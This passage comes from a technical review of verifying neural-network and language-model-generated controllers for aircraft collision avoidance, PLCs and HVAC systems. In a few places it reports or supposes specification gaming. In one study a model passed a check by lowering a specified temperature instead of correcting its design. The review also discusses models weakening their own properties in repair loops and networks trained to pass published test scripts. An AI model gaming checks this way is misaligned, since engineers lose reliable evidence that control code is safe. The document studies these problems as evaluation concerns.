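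They found one in less than a minute. Because the rounding might have caused the collision, they replayed the encounter with the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one case the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passed from −180° to +180°. Both angles mean straight behind, but the network's input jumped from one end of its range to the other.

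Bak and Tran also simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters, the number used in an earlier evaluation of the networks. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, only about one encounter in 21 million ended in a collision, so a tester could easily have run a batch without seeing any.

The result applies only to networks from an early prototype, not to the system that RTCA standardised in 2020. Bak and Tran ran only the networks, so the tables might have led to some of the same collisions. Regulators judge such systems by the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A system with a low risk ratio can still cause a few collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

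Bak and Tran obtained a proof in about 32 minutes for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covers only the networks with rounded inputs, which amount to a large table. At 964 feet per second, the original networks again failed to prevent a collision.

### Closed-loop proofs for simpler networks

Much of the later work uses open-source networks called HCAS and VCAS, simplified versions of the horizontal and vertical logic. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) computed a set containing every state that an aircraft following the vertical networks could reach. The set included no near collisions when the pilot responded as assumed, but eventually included some when they allowed more sluggish responses. Because the method overestimates the reachable states, the second result means that the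 safety proof failed, but doesn't show that a collision could happen.

An input-output check can also prove closed-loop safety if the property being checked is derived from the aircraft's motion. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on an earlier proof of which advisories keep the aircraft safe in each state. If the network always chooses one of these, each safe state leads to another, just as the tank stays in its recoverable set under the Simplex architecture. The check succeeded for the cases "do not climb" and "do not descend" in about 20 minutes each. It also found a case in which the network reversed an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, ordering a descent at that rate, and a near collision followed six seconds later.

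The ten properties from 2017 had no such link to the aircraft's motion, but they are still widely used. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes them as a benchmark with 186 instances, four properties on all 45 networks and six on one network each. Faster results on this benchmark are progress in verifying networks, but they don't resolve the collisions that Bak and Tran found.

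### Using the network only where it agrees

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, a group that included Airbus engineers, instead treated the table itself as the requirement and asked where the network agrees with it. They divided the space of encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring points in the table. For each box, a verification program checked whether every advisory the network could give inside it matched the table's advisory at one or more corners. A fast, approximate program handled most boxes, and Reluplex and a similar tool handled the rest.

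The designers stored the original table entries for every box that failed. In flight, a small check module finds the box for the current encounter, then uses the table if that box is on the stored list and runs the network otherwise. This combines imitation with a fallback, but the switch depends on an offline proof of disagreement rather than a monitor that reacts to problems in flight. The table can also take over without having to recover from a difficult state, because it needs only the current encounter and the previous advisory.

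The published design covered aircraft at the same altitude and a single pair of speeds, 438 and 414 feet per second, which gave 304,000 boxes. The group considered these speeds the worst case most of the time, but Bak and Tran's random collisions mostly involved a slow aircraft and a much faster intruder. The rule is also loose at the boundaries between advisories. If one corner of a box has the advisory "strong left" and another has "strong right", the network may output either anywhere inside the box.

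Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built the first open version of this design, for HCAS and VCAS. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored each error in a table:

| System | Grid points where the networks are right | Networks | Stored table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB |
| VCAS | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

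In this design, even a badly trained network gives the right answer at every grid point, though it needs a larger table. The system rounds encounters that fall between grid points to the nearest point, so its guarantee is narrower than that of Damour's boxes, which cover continuous regions. The demonstration is much smaller than the real system. HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, and Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu range would need about 1.2 billion states per network instead of 53,792.

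### An exact copy without a neural network

Boniol and colleagues question whether the network is needed. They converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the encounter that stores identical branches only once. Because large regions of the table share an advisory, each of the five tables shrinks from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. The group checked the generated code against every entry.

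They also compared five of the original networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where it was a turn. An overall average can hide this difference, because if nine out of ten states are clear of conflict, a network that agrees in 98 percent of those and 57 percent of the rest still agrees in 94 percent overall. Some of the mismatches may be harmless, such as a strong left turn instead of a weak one. Others may come from a difference between editions, since these tables have ten values for the time until vertical separation is lost and the networks were built for nine.

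The diagrams are exact copies of the tables' final advisories, but ACAS X also uses the costs behind those advisories. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe how it interpolates the costs between grid points and, because its sensors are imperfect, averages them over the intruder's possible positions. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be at either of two points. At the first, continuing has a cost of 10 and turning left has a cost of 12. At the second, continuing has a cost of 100 and turning left has a cost of 20. The averages are 55 for continuing and 16 for turning left, so the system should turn left. A diagram that stores only the best advisory gives "clear of conflict" for the first point and "left" for the second, with no way to choose between them. Boniol and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams also can't handle several intruders at once, because ACAS Xu then has to combine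 the costs.

Both 2026 designs guarantee agreement with a table, but neither proves that the aircraft avoids collisions. They rely on the simulations and flight tests behind the standard for evidence that the table is safe. Collision avoidance cannot be proved for the original 45 networks over their full operating range, because Bak and Tran found counterexamples. Existing closed-loop proofs cover simplified networks, restricted speeds or particular advisories.

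### Why this case was tractable

Each of the 45 networks has only five inputs. One complete ACAS Xu table has 10 × 12 × 12 × 41 × 39 × 39 entries, or about 90 million, and a computer can check them all. An air handler with 20 zones has far too many states to check this way. Even with each room temperature rounded to one of ten levels, there are 10²⁰ combinations of temperatures, and dampers, valves, timers and the weather add more.

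The tables also define an output for every state, and each output depends only on the current encounter and the previous advisory. A Guideline 36 sequence written in CDL is executable too, but its output depends on stored integrals and timers, so an engineer would have to add all of these to the state before comparing the sequence with a neural network in this way.

Finally, the motion of two aircraft follows from geometry. Bak and Tran could calculate where an aircraft had been one second earlier from its speed and turn rate alone, and the same equations apply to every aircraft that can fly the turn. Calculating a room's temperature a minute earlier would require accounting for its walls, its occupants and how well its ducts are balanced, so a closed-loop proof for one building would not carry over to another without a new model.

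## Experiments in which language models write control code

Collision avoidance was hard to prove because the neural network itself chose the turns. Instead of controlling a plant directly, a language model can write an ordinary control program, which an engineer checks before loading it into a controller. The finished program doesn't change while it runs, and the tools that verify human-written programs work on it too. The value of the check depends on where the specification used to judge the program came from. In experiments since 2024, specifications have come from a published standard, from engineers, from existing programs, and sometimes from the same language model that wrote the code.

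### Generate, compile, verify, repair

*LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024), from the University of California, Irvine, and Siemens, describes a loop that runs until the program passes its checks:

1. An engineer describes the task in plain language, and the language model plans a finite state machine for it.
2. The model turns the plan into Structured Text for a Siemens PLC.
3. The MATIEC compiler looks for syntax errors. The software returns them to the model one at a time, because a single missing semicolon can cause several more errors further down.
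4. The model translates the plant's constraints into the input language of the model checker nuXmv, which searches for a violation.
5. If nuXmv finds one, the report goes back to the model, which revises the code.

A counterexample gives the language model much more information for correcting a program than a report that the check failed. If a program lacks the pump interlock from the earlier tank example, the model checker returns a scan in which the pump runs despite the high-level signal, which points directly to the missing condition.

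Fakih and colleagues report that the loop raised the success rate, measured as the share of 40 test files that compiled, from 47 to 72 percent. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a fine-tuned version of Code Llama 34B, which did best at 72.5 percent. The files came from a public library, so the models may have seen them in training. In *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model*, Zhang and de Sousa (2025) find this weakness in several such studies. Fakih and colleagues also ran a verified program on the storage module of a miniature factory.

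Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, object that LLM4PLC verifies only the design. nuXmv can prove a design correct even if the model drops a condition when translating it into Structured Text. Their system divides the work among several language-model agents and verifies the code itself. People checked the properties for its 23 test tasks. With GPT-4o, it passed 8 of the 16 easy tasks (50 percent) and 2 of the 7 medium ones (28.6 percent). *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) reports a "verifiable rate" of 68 and 42.3 percent for the same system and model, apparently a different or later measure. *AutoPLC* (2024), which gives the language model worked examples and a manufacturer's instructions, reports a pass rate of 78 percent on the same 23 tasks. Each task changes the overall score by more than four percentage points.

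*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects generated programs to a simulated plant and scores task success and safety violations separately, because a program that never starts a motor can satisfy every safety property. The benchmark has 100 synthetic tasks, based on industrial programs and engineering documents, and 473 combinations of task and operating condition. It also measures how many of the programs that pass a basic check of format and inputs then fail the task or violate safety in simulation. *SemaPLC* (2026) presents an agent that can finish a job only after the required checks appear in a log.

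### Ten plant descriptions from ABB

In process plants, the specification is often a control narrative, a prose document of 5 to more than 500 pages. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a study from the automation company ABB, used GPT-5 to turn such narratives into function block diagrams, in which lines connect ready-made blocks for sensors, valves and control loops. Because customers' narratives are confidential, the study used ten new ones that a language model generated, seven from textbook passages and three from plant diagrams. Experienced engineers cross-checked them. The narratives have 65 sections in total and cover plants such as a refinery, a steelworks and a wastewater works.

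An answer counted as correct if it matched a reference diagram that experts had reviewed. GPT-5 identified the control strategy in every section, made 98.6 percent of the connections that belong to the strategy, and set 168 of 173 alarm values correctly. The connection score covers only about 200 connections, or roughly three per section, while the diagram for a single fertiliser reactor has 32. The score also leaves out the "glue logic" that links the blocks, including interlocks, because engineers can arrange that logic in many valid ways.

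One narrative, for instance, permits acid to flow into a reactor only while the level is between 20 and 90 percent. Koziolek and colleagues found that GPT-5 formulated interlocks as correct logic, but they also acknowledge that it sometimes improvised or omitted safety features such as permitted ranges, because the test library had no suitable blocks. A diagram could therefore score 100 percent without this limit. Treating the narrative as a source of requirements would avoid the problem of many valid arrangements, because a model checker could test

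□(acid flow permitted ⇒ 20% < level < 90%)

on any diagram, however its author had connected the blocks. Koziolek and colleagues did no formal verification or simulation of the diagrams. They rely on pre-tested blocks and on the tests that engineers already perform before a plant starts.

The reported labour saving of 94 to 96 percent compares five minutes of corrections with an estimated 86 to 128 minutes of manual work per section. It excludes the review of what the diagram does, which takes an estimated median of 43 minutes and is necessary either way. Including the review in both totals reduces the saving to between 63 and 72 percent. This range is also uncertain, because Koziolek and colleagues estimated the manual time as two to three times the review time.

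### Guideline 36 clauses as prompts

*Automating Modelica Module Generation Using Large Language Models* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, tested whether language models could write modules in the Control Description Language. For each of five tasks, engineers wrote a short prompt giving the inputs, outputs and control rules. Three prompts summarised clauses of Guideline 36 on a bypass valve, requests to the chiller plant and a relief damper. The other two covered switching a chiller and setting the speed of a cooling-tower fan.

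GPT-4o failed on all five tasks when given only the prompt, so the later trials used Claude Sonnet 4 with the relevant blocks from the library. An automatic search for these blocks sometimes returned "Or" when the task needed "And", because the documentation of "Or" contains the word "and". The researchers replaced this search with one that matched exact names. The software then compiled and simulated each module and returned any errors to Claude.

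Two experts judged whether the modules behaved correctly, and 25 of their 30 verdicts were positive. All five negative verdicts concerned the cooling-tower fan or the plant requests. The experts estimated that a faulty module would take one to eight hours to repair. One expert estimated that writing a module from scratch would take six to eight hours, and the other estimated eight to twelve, so the longest repairs could take as long as writing a new module. The headline claim of a reduction from 10–20 hours to 4–6 is based on a longer manual time than either expert gave.

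Claude Sonnet 4 is an old model by late 2026, so the kinds of error matter more than the score. Reversed control action was a frequent error. The bypass valve has to open when too little water flows through the chiller, but in some attempts the generated loop closed it. Such a module compiles and runs without an error message, but it would make the shortage worse. Wan and colleagues suggest running a short closed-loop simulation to check that the output moves in the right direction. Claude also mixed components from different versions of the library, an error that the compiler can catch.

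The specification in these trials is an engineer's summary of the standard. If the summary leaves out an exception, a module can pass without implementing it. The library already contains published Guideline 36 sequences, and Claude may have seen some of them in training. Success on these clauses may therefore not carry over to a sequence written for an unusual building.

### Existing programs as the specification

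An old program can also be the reference for a new one. Zhang and de Sousa generated random sequential function charts, which are diagrams of steps and the conditions for moving between them, and converted each chart into a ladder diagram. They asked GPT-4o mini to recover the chart and compared its structure with the original. With a few examples in the prompt, the model succeeded on 14 percent of the most varied set of charts. Fine-tuning on 100 pairs raised this to 79 percent, and the best result on a simpler set was 91 percent. A common error was omitting a branch that should run in parallel with the others. The original chart is an exact reference, but the charts had no inputs, outputs or actions, so the test provides little evidence about controlling a machine.

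In *LLM4SFC*, Glick, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025) started with 2,390 charts from 34 industrial projects at Bosch. GPT-4o wrote a description of each chart, and various models then tried to write a chart from the description. With up to ten attempts, o3-mini produced valid charts 99 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 97 percent. A model checker also tested for structural faults, such as a jump out of a parallel branch or a final step that the program can't reach. None of these checks would detect a chart that opens a drain valve while filling the tank.

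Glick and colleagues trained a neural network to score how well code matches text, and used it to measure whether the charts' behaviour matched the descriptions. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 0.920 and o3-mini 0.914, although Phi-4 produced valid charts only 70 percent of the time. A similarity score that ranks Phi-4 higher despite this can't replace a test of behaviour. Any interlock in the original program that GPT-4o left out of its description was also missing from the specification.

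In *Trace2ST* (2026), Claude agents work without a description of the existing program and write Structured Text to reproduce its recorded inputs and outputs. This suits old equipment whose source code is lost, but a recording constrains the new program only in situations that occurred. For example, if nobody pressed the emergency button during recording, a program that ignores the button can match every trace.

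### A hidden reference with tolerance bands

Joo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications*, tested current language models on the related task of writing plant models rather than controllers. Each plant model is a list of the components, connections and sizes of an HVAC system, from which software builds a simulation. The protocol applies four tests in order. The list must have a valid format, the software must be able to build a simulation from it, the simulation must settle into a physically possible state, and the temperatures, dew points and airflows must match those of a reference model that the language model never sees.

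The last test needs a tolerance, because two engineers may reasonably choose slightly different coils. Joo and colleagues raised and lowered each size in the reference by 20 percent, one at a time, and recorded how much the results changed. They widened very narrow ranges to at least 0.5 °C or 1 percent of airflow on either side of the reference value. A generated model passes if its results lie within these ranges.

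Each language model attempted 14 systems five times, with up to three repairs after an error message:

| Language model | Passed all four tests at first attempt | Passed after up to three repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37.1% | 92.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 25.7% | 71.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.0% | 61.4% |
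| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.4% | 7.1% |

Seven of the eight each produced a list that the software could build in at least 98.6 percent of trials, so a test of that step alone would have rated them equal. Some simulations settled into the wrong state, and in one of these the supply air was 18.8 °C too warm.

Two of the protocol's problems would also affect a test of control code. First, the error message gave the range that a result had missed, and the language model could use this to pass without correcting its mistake. In one trial, Claude Haiku 5.5 kept the oversized heater it had chosen and lowered the heating medium's temperature from the specified 142 °C to 117 °C, which brought the exhaust air into range. Joo and colleagues found changed operating values in 13 of the 372 passing trials. Second, the hidden reference contained choices that the instructions left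 open. In 39 failed trials, the model had picked a large heater that the sizing guide allowed, but the reference used a smaller one.

The tolerance for a controller could be calibrated the same way, by varying the tuning values of its reference. In the earlier trim and respond example, the 32 Pa cap brought the new duct-pressure setpoint to 152 Pa. Varying the cap by 20 percent gives a range of 145.6 to 158.4 Pa, and varying the rule's other values by the same amount makes no difference in this step. The 2018 edition's result, 140 Pa, falls outside the range. The tolerance therefore allows for different tuning but not for a different rule, which makes it a better-justified margin for judging imitation, though it still doesn't test whether the rooms get enough air.

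### When the same model writes the code and the specification

The experiments differ in who decided what counts as correct:

| Experiment | Source of the specification | Basis for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fakih and colleagues | The language model that wrote the code, working from an engineer's description | The design satisfies the model's own version of the constraints |
| Liu and colleagues | Properties checked by people in the tests; a language model in use, if the user supplies none | The code satisfies the properties |
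| Koziolek and colleagues | Narratives generated by a language model and checked by engineers | Main connections and alarm values match a reviewed diagram |
| Wan and colleagues | Engineers' prompts, three of them based on Guideline 36 | Experts accept the behaviour |
| Glick and colleagues | GPT-4o's descriptions of existing programs | The chart is valid and structurally sound |
| Zhang and de Sousa | Randomly generated charts | The structure matches the original |
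| Joo and colleagues | A hidden reference model, with descriptions by other language models or engineers | Simulated behaviour lies within the ranges |

Evidence is weakest when the same language model writes the specification and the code, because one misinterpretation can affect both. For example, suppose a reactor may receive acid only when it is between 20 and 90 percent full. If the language model omits the lower limit from both, the program closes the acid valve at 90 percent and the property requires only that. The model checker then proves the property for every possible input, even though the program lets acid flow into an almost empty reactor.

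Suppose a language model misreads one requirement in ten. If an engineer writes the property to be proved and independently makes the same mistake one time in ten, 1 percent of the requirements will be wrong in a program that passes. If the language model also writes the property, and repeats its misreading eight times in ten, the figure rises to 8 percent, even though the proof is sound in both cases.

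If a model in a repair loop can edit both the program and its properties, it can respond to a failed property by correcting the program or weakening the property, and the loop stops after either change. An engineer should therefore finalize the properties before the first program is generated and prevent the model from changing them. Properties written by the same model still have some use, since they catch slips where the code departs from the model's own plan. They are also short, so an engineer may be able to correct ten of them in the time it takes to understand one program.

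Wan and colleagues had a language model judge the finished modules. In the trials where this judge was in the loop, it approved only the relief damper, which one of the two experts rejected and the other did not rate. That expert rejected all five modules from these trials but accepted two of the five from trials without the judge. The sample is tiny. The models date from mid-2025, and a current model might judge better, but it would still need a source for the intended behaviour other than its own reading of the prompt.

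Joo and colleagues controlled for a different kind of shared authorship, in the task descriptions. They compared descriptions of six systems written by Claude Sonnet 5, practising engineers and GPT-5.6 Terra. Neither model was among those tested. The pass rates were 83.8, 80.0 and 79.2 percent respectively, and the Claude models under test did no better on the descriptions by Claude. The wording of a task therefore seems to matter little. But the pass criterion was the same hidden reference each time, so the result doesn't show that a language model can safely write its own criterion.

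### A fixed program and a model that decides at every step

A control program generated in advance needs a full check once, and again whenever somebody changes it. A language model that issues commands itself makes a new decision each time, and one good decision doesn't guarantee that the next will be good. If it decides every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day, or 105,120 a year. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 would then mean about ten bad commands a year. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than this, an engineer would need about 30,000 decisions without an error, or 104 days of operation, under conditions like those the model will face later. If the provider then updates the model, the engineer would have to start the count again.

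Errors in a generated program have different consequences from errors by a model that runs the building directly. One in six of the experts' verdicts on Claude's building modules was negative, and such problems take a few hours to repair before installation. A model that made one bad decision in six while running the building would make 48 bad decisions a day. However, an error that the checks miss in a fixed program recurs whenever the same conditions do, while a language model might choose differently the next time.

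The fixed program also lacks some of the benefits of a learned controller. For example, it can't use a maintenance note about a broken sensor unless its author provided an input for that. Most of the generated programs follow existing control practice, so they save engineering time rather than energy. An engineer could also use such a program as the fallback for a learned controller, if someone other than the language model has specified what the program must do.

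Writing control code is separate from running it only if the language model can't load its own code onto the controller. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* warns that an uncontrolled action by a language model on industrial hardware can damage equipment and stop production. An agent that can write to a live PLC during development can affect the plant before anyone has finished checking the program.

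## Bench tests of whether a controller follows a standard sequence

A correct control program can still work incorrectly after a contractor has loaded it onto a controller, set its parameters and connected its sensors. Building engineers therefore also test the finished controller by feeding it measurements and recording its commands. Cheng and colleagues describe a draft method of test for Guideline 36 that is meant to become a standard. It was designed for conventional programs, but most of its steps could in principle be run on a neural network.

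### Scripted inputs and expected outputs

In the draft method, the program runs on a real building controller on a bench. A computer communicates with it over BACnet, a network protocol that lets building devices share named values, called points, such as a room temperature or a valve command. The test has five steps:

1. The user selects the tests that apply to the program.
2. The user sets the program's parameters to preset values, generally the guideline's defaults, so that different tuning can't cause a different result.
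3. The user fills in an index that links each point in the test scripts to a point on the controller.
4. Software works through the scripts, which are spreadsheets. Each step gives a value for every input and an expected value for every monitored output.
5. At each step the software writes the inputs, reads the outputs, and passes or fails each output depending on whether it is within a tolerance.

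The steps come in groups called test blocks. Every block starts with an initialization step, which brings the controller to a known state regardless of what it was doing before. The later steps then continue from one another. This matters for any rule with memory, such as the one that starts a zone's pressure request above a damper opening of 95 percent and stops it below 85 percent. A simplified block for this rule might be:

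| Step | Damper position written | Expected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 50% | Not scored |
| 1 | 90% | 0 |
| 2 | 96% | 1 |
| 3 | 90% | 1 |
| 4 | 84% | 0 |

The test writes the same damper position in steps 1 and 3, but the expected results differ. Without the initialization step, a zone that was already sending a request would fail step 1 even if its program was correct.

Manufacturers can use Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Guideline 36 Conformance Test v2.0*, open-source software developed with the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, to run test scripts on their products. Script writers can also use it to check that the scripts exercise the intended logic and contain accurate expected results, since the expected values can be wrong too.

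### The pilot on a room-airflow program

Cheng and colleagues developed the method while testing one manufacturer's program for a VAV terminal with reheat, a unit that controls a room's airflow and can warm the air with a small coil. The program needed small changes before the test could start. Many required points were not visible or writable over the network, and several minor ones were missing. The team had to replace one programming block to make a point writable.

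At first, many tests failed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the control logic. The team had mapped points incorrectly, misconfigured the controller, or made mistakes in the scripts and the test software. As they fixed these problems, the pass rate rose above 90 percent in each of four sets of test blocks. Some of the remaining failures came from real differences between the program and the guideline, and others came from the software and the testbed.

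The 90 percent is a share of individual readings, because every monitored point at every step counts as one test. A block with 20 steps and ten monitored points contains 200 tests, so a program that gets the heating valve wrong in all five heating steps would still pass 97.5 percent of them. The team also developed the scripts and software against the same program, so the rising pass rate mainly shows that the test was improving. Planting known errors in a program and counting how many the scripts catch would better measure how well the method detects faults.

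For a second manufacturer's program, the team repeated only the point mapping, which caused no significant difficulty. Statewide Electric ETP's *Automated Guideline 36 Validation*, a summary of the same project, reports that the pilot tests also covered an open-source implementation of Guideline 36. According to Cheng and colleagues, ASHRAE set up a committee in 2026 to turn the draft into a standard. The committee, SPC 236, is responsible for a "Method of Test for Control Programming Conformance with HVAC Sequences of Operation".

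### NIST's tests with a simulated building

In *Commissioning ASHRAE High-Performance Sequences of Operation*, Milesi Ferretti, Galler and colleagues (2019) connected real building controllers to a computer model of a small office with six zones. The control program came from the ASHRAE research project that preceded Guideline 36. The pilot used test software from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had tried the software on an air handler several years earlier.

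At first, the air handler didn't respond to some of the values the software wrote. The control program read its inputs from internal variables that weren't connected to the corresponding BACnet points, so the points displayed the results of control actions but couldn't influence those actions. The researchers had to change the program before testing it.

One script then raised the airflow setpoints of two zones to make them request more duct pressure. The pressure setpoint rose by 15.5 Pa every two minutes, and fell by the same amount after the requests stopped. Under the guideline's defaults, it should have fallen by about 12 Pa per step and risen by more, up to 32 Pa, in response to several extra requests. The right parameters had been entered, so Milesi Ferretti and colleagues suspected that a fixed value inside the program was overriding them. An inspector who only read the parameters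 would have missed this. An automatic check could also have missed it if it compared the result with the script's description, which gave the expected rise as 15 Pa.

The program also failed the freeze-protection test, because it lacked the three stages that Guideline 36 prescribes. In another test, the fan's start/stop signal correctly switched to "stop" when the building was unoccupied, but the fan's speed command did not go to zero. The fan would not have run, but a script that monitored only the speed command would have reported a fault.

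Another test checked whether the supply-air temperature followed its setpoint, regardless of how the program computed its outputs. The researchers raised the setpoint by 2.8 °C three times, at 20-minute intervals, and then lowered it in the same way. Each time, the air temperature was within 0.4 °C of the new setpoint 20 minutes later. Air handlers rarely have to change their supply temperature this much in an hour, but with a simulated building the researchers could try it without risking equipment. This tested the closed loop because the simulated air responded to the valves and dampers, whereas in the draft method scripts set every input.

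Pertzborn and Galler (2026), in *Experimental Comparison of Commercial Implementations of Guideline 36 and Legacy Controller Sequences*, extended the approach by connecting the simulated building and its commercial controllers to a laboratory with real chillers and a real air handler. They compared Guideline 36 sequences with older ones under repeatable weather and room loads, so only the control system changed. The platform measures how a sequence affects the building's operation, so it is better suited than a script to testing a controller that is meant to deviate from the guideline.

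### Recorded traces against a simulated reference

An engineer can also test a controller while it is running a building, without writing any values to it. In *Verification of Control Sequences within OpenBuildingControl*, Wetter, Gautier and colleagues record the controller's inputs and outputs, feed the inputs into a version of the sequence written in the Control Description Language (CDL), and compare the two sets of outputs. The software draws a band around the CDL version's output curve, with one tolerance for time and another for value, and reports where the recorded curve leaves the band.

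They tried this on a cooling valve in a building on Berkeley Lab's campus, with data recorded every five seconds. They had to multiply the proportional gain by 9/5 because the building's program measured temperature in degrees Fahrenheit and CDL in kelvin. They also had to account for the two systems' opposite conventions for the direction of control. After these adjustments the curves almost coincided. The recorded signal left the band by less than 2 percent, and only while the system was starting up after a long shutdown. The differences between the curves came from how the two programs added up the integral term and kept it from winding up.

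The agreement shows that the comparison works, but it isn't evidence that the valve followed a published standard, because Wetter and colleagues had written the CDL version themselves to match the building's existing program. They also distinguish this kind of verification from validation, which would test whether the sequence meets the building owner's needs. *OpenBuildingControl*, a longer account of the project, suggests that manufacturers use reference implementations in the same way to test their products during development.

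Recorded traces contain readings from real sensors in real weather, but a trace from June doesn't test freeze protection. A script can test it in a few minutes, though with invented measurements.

### Certification in California

California has made Guideline 36 programming part of its energy code, although no standard test exists yet. The 2025 code, in force since January 2026, contains prescriptive requirements based on the guideline. One of them covers resetting duct pressure, according to the California Energy Commission's *Blueprint* (2025). The control program must come from a certified library. The commission's *2025 Reference Appendices for the 2025 Building Energy Efficiency Standards* (2025) sets out the certification procedure. The manufacturer declares under penalty of perjury that its library conforms and submits a list of points, a test plan with the inputs and outputs of each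 test, and documentation of the programming, such as screenshots.

The manufacturer therefore chooses its own tests, but the appendix lists the logic they must cover at a minimum, including trim and respond, minimum airflows and automatic fault detection. The appendix also requires the library to contain nearly all of the guideline's air-handler section, but the validation list omits freeze protection, the test that NIST's program failed. The code refers to the 2021 edition of Guideline 36, so a certified library can differ from the current edition.

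Resnick (2026), in *Two JA18-Certified Control Libraries Now on the CEC List*, found two certified libraries by late April 2026, both from companies owned by Carrier. California Energy Commission staff told Resnick that review time depends partly on how complete the manufacturer's evidence is, so they do more than file the declaration. But the Commission does not claim that certified equipment conforms to its listing, and Carrier's *California Title 24 JA18 Compliance* disclaims any guarantee that the resulting controls suit a particular project. According to Cheng and colleagues, some manufacturers have already used the draft method of test to prepare for certification. This makes their evidence easier to compare.

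### The same tests on a learned controller

Suppose an engineer uses the draft method to test a neural network that controls an air handler. The engineer can't set the trim amount or response cap to the guideline's default, because the network has neither. It may also have no heating loop or request count to map. If the engineer leaves out these points and runs the rest of the test, a script for duct pressure will require 152 Pa after five requests from a building with 20 zones, as in the earlier example. The script will give the same failing result to a network that saves energy by supplying every room at 135 Pa and to one that gives a room too little air at 60 Pa.

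The initialization step may not bring a learned controller to a known state. Holding the inputs steady for long enough clears a conventional program's timers and brings its loops to a predictable state. A recurrent neural network carries an internal state from one step to the next, so it may not settle in the same state every time. A language model whose prompt contains its previous actions may have the same problem. Restarting the network before each block makes the test repeatable, but the test then no longer covers a network that has been running for three weeks. Even the conventional cooling valve at Berkeley Lab disagreed with its reference mainly after a long shutdown. An engineer could look for such effects by running the same block after a simulated heat wave and after a simulated cold night, without a restart, and comparing the outputs.

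The limited number of test steps is also a much bigger problem when the controller is a neural network. The request rule has thresholds at 85 and 95 percent, and four well-placed steps can check both. A program written from the guideline will probably change its behaviour at those thresholds and nowhere else. A network could behave differently at 91 percent, or at 91 percent only when it is humid outside, and nothing in the guideline suggests testing there. Testing every combination of five inputs at ten levels each takes 100,000 steps, or 69 days at one minute per step, and still leaves gaps between the levels. Developers could also train a network on the published scripts so that it gives the expected answer at exactly the tested points. The engineer would need to keep some scripts secret or vary their values.

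Scripted readings may also be unlike anything in the network's training. In a script, the room stays at 18 °C however far the network opens the heating valve. A network trained on a building that warms up when the valve opens might respond as if the heater were broken. That response is useful to know, but it gives little evidence of how the network behaves when the heating works normally.

Several kinds of test remain useful if the engineer replaces exact expected values with limits, or connects the controller to a simulated building:

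| Test | Value for a learned controller |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing the required points | Useful, since a monitor and a fallback controller need many of the same points |
| Fan on or off in each operating mode | Useful as written |
| Zone airflow at given heating and cooling signals | Useful if rewritten as a minimum and maximum airflow |
| Supply air follows a changed setpoint, in a simulated building | Useful if the controller accepts a setpoint |
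| Freeze protection | Useful for the fan shutdown as written, and for the 6 °C limit in a simulated building |
| Size of trim-and-respond steps | Measures imitation only |
| Comparison of a recorded trace with a CDL reference | Measures imitation only |

The guideline's fault-detection rules also help because most of them compare measurements with each other or with a setpoint, regardless of what computed the commands. One rule reports a fault when the air handler changes its operating state too often, for example between cooling with outdoor air alone and cooling with the chilled-water coil. NIST triggered it with eight changes in an hour. This rule partly makes up for the lack of a rule against violent swings, but a network that moved the chilled-water valve between 40 and 90 percent every five minutes, without changing the operating state, would not trigger it.

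The draft method fits best where a learned controller only issues setpoints and a conventional program still drives the dampers and valves. The engineer can test that program, and any fallback sequence, with the existing scripts. The engineer should also add setpoints that trim and respond would never produce, such as a jump in the duct pressure setpoint from 25 to 300 Pa in one step, because the conventional program must handle any setpoint the learned controller sends.

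## Simulated comparisons of learned controllers with Guideline 36

Researchers can simulate a learned controller and Guideline 36 in the same model building, with identical weather and occupancy, to see how differences in their commands affect the rooms and the electricity bill. A bench script can reveal those differences but not their effects. Simulation studies mostly use the guideline as a baseline whose energy use and comfort the learned controller should beat, and make little use of its clauses as requirements.

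### How hard Guideline 36 is to beat

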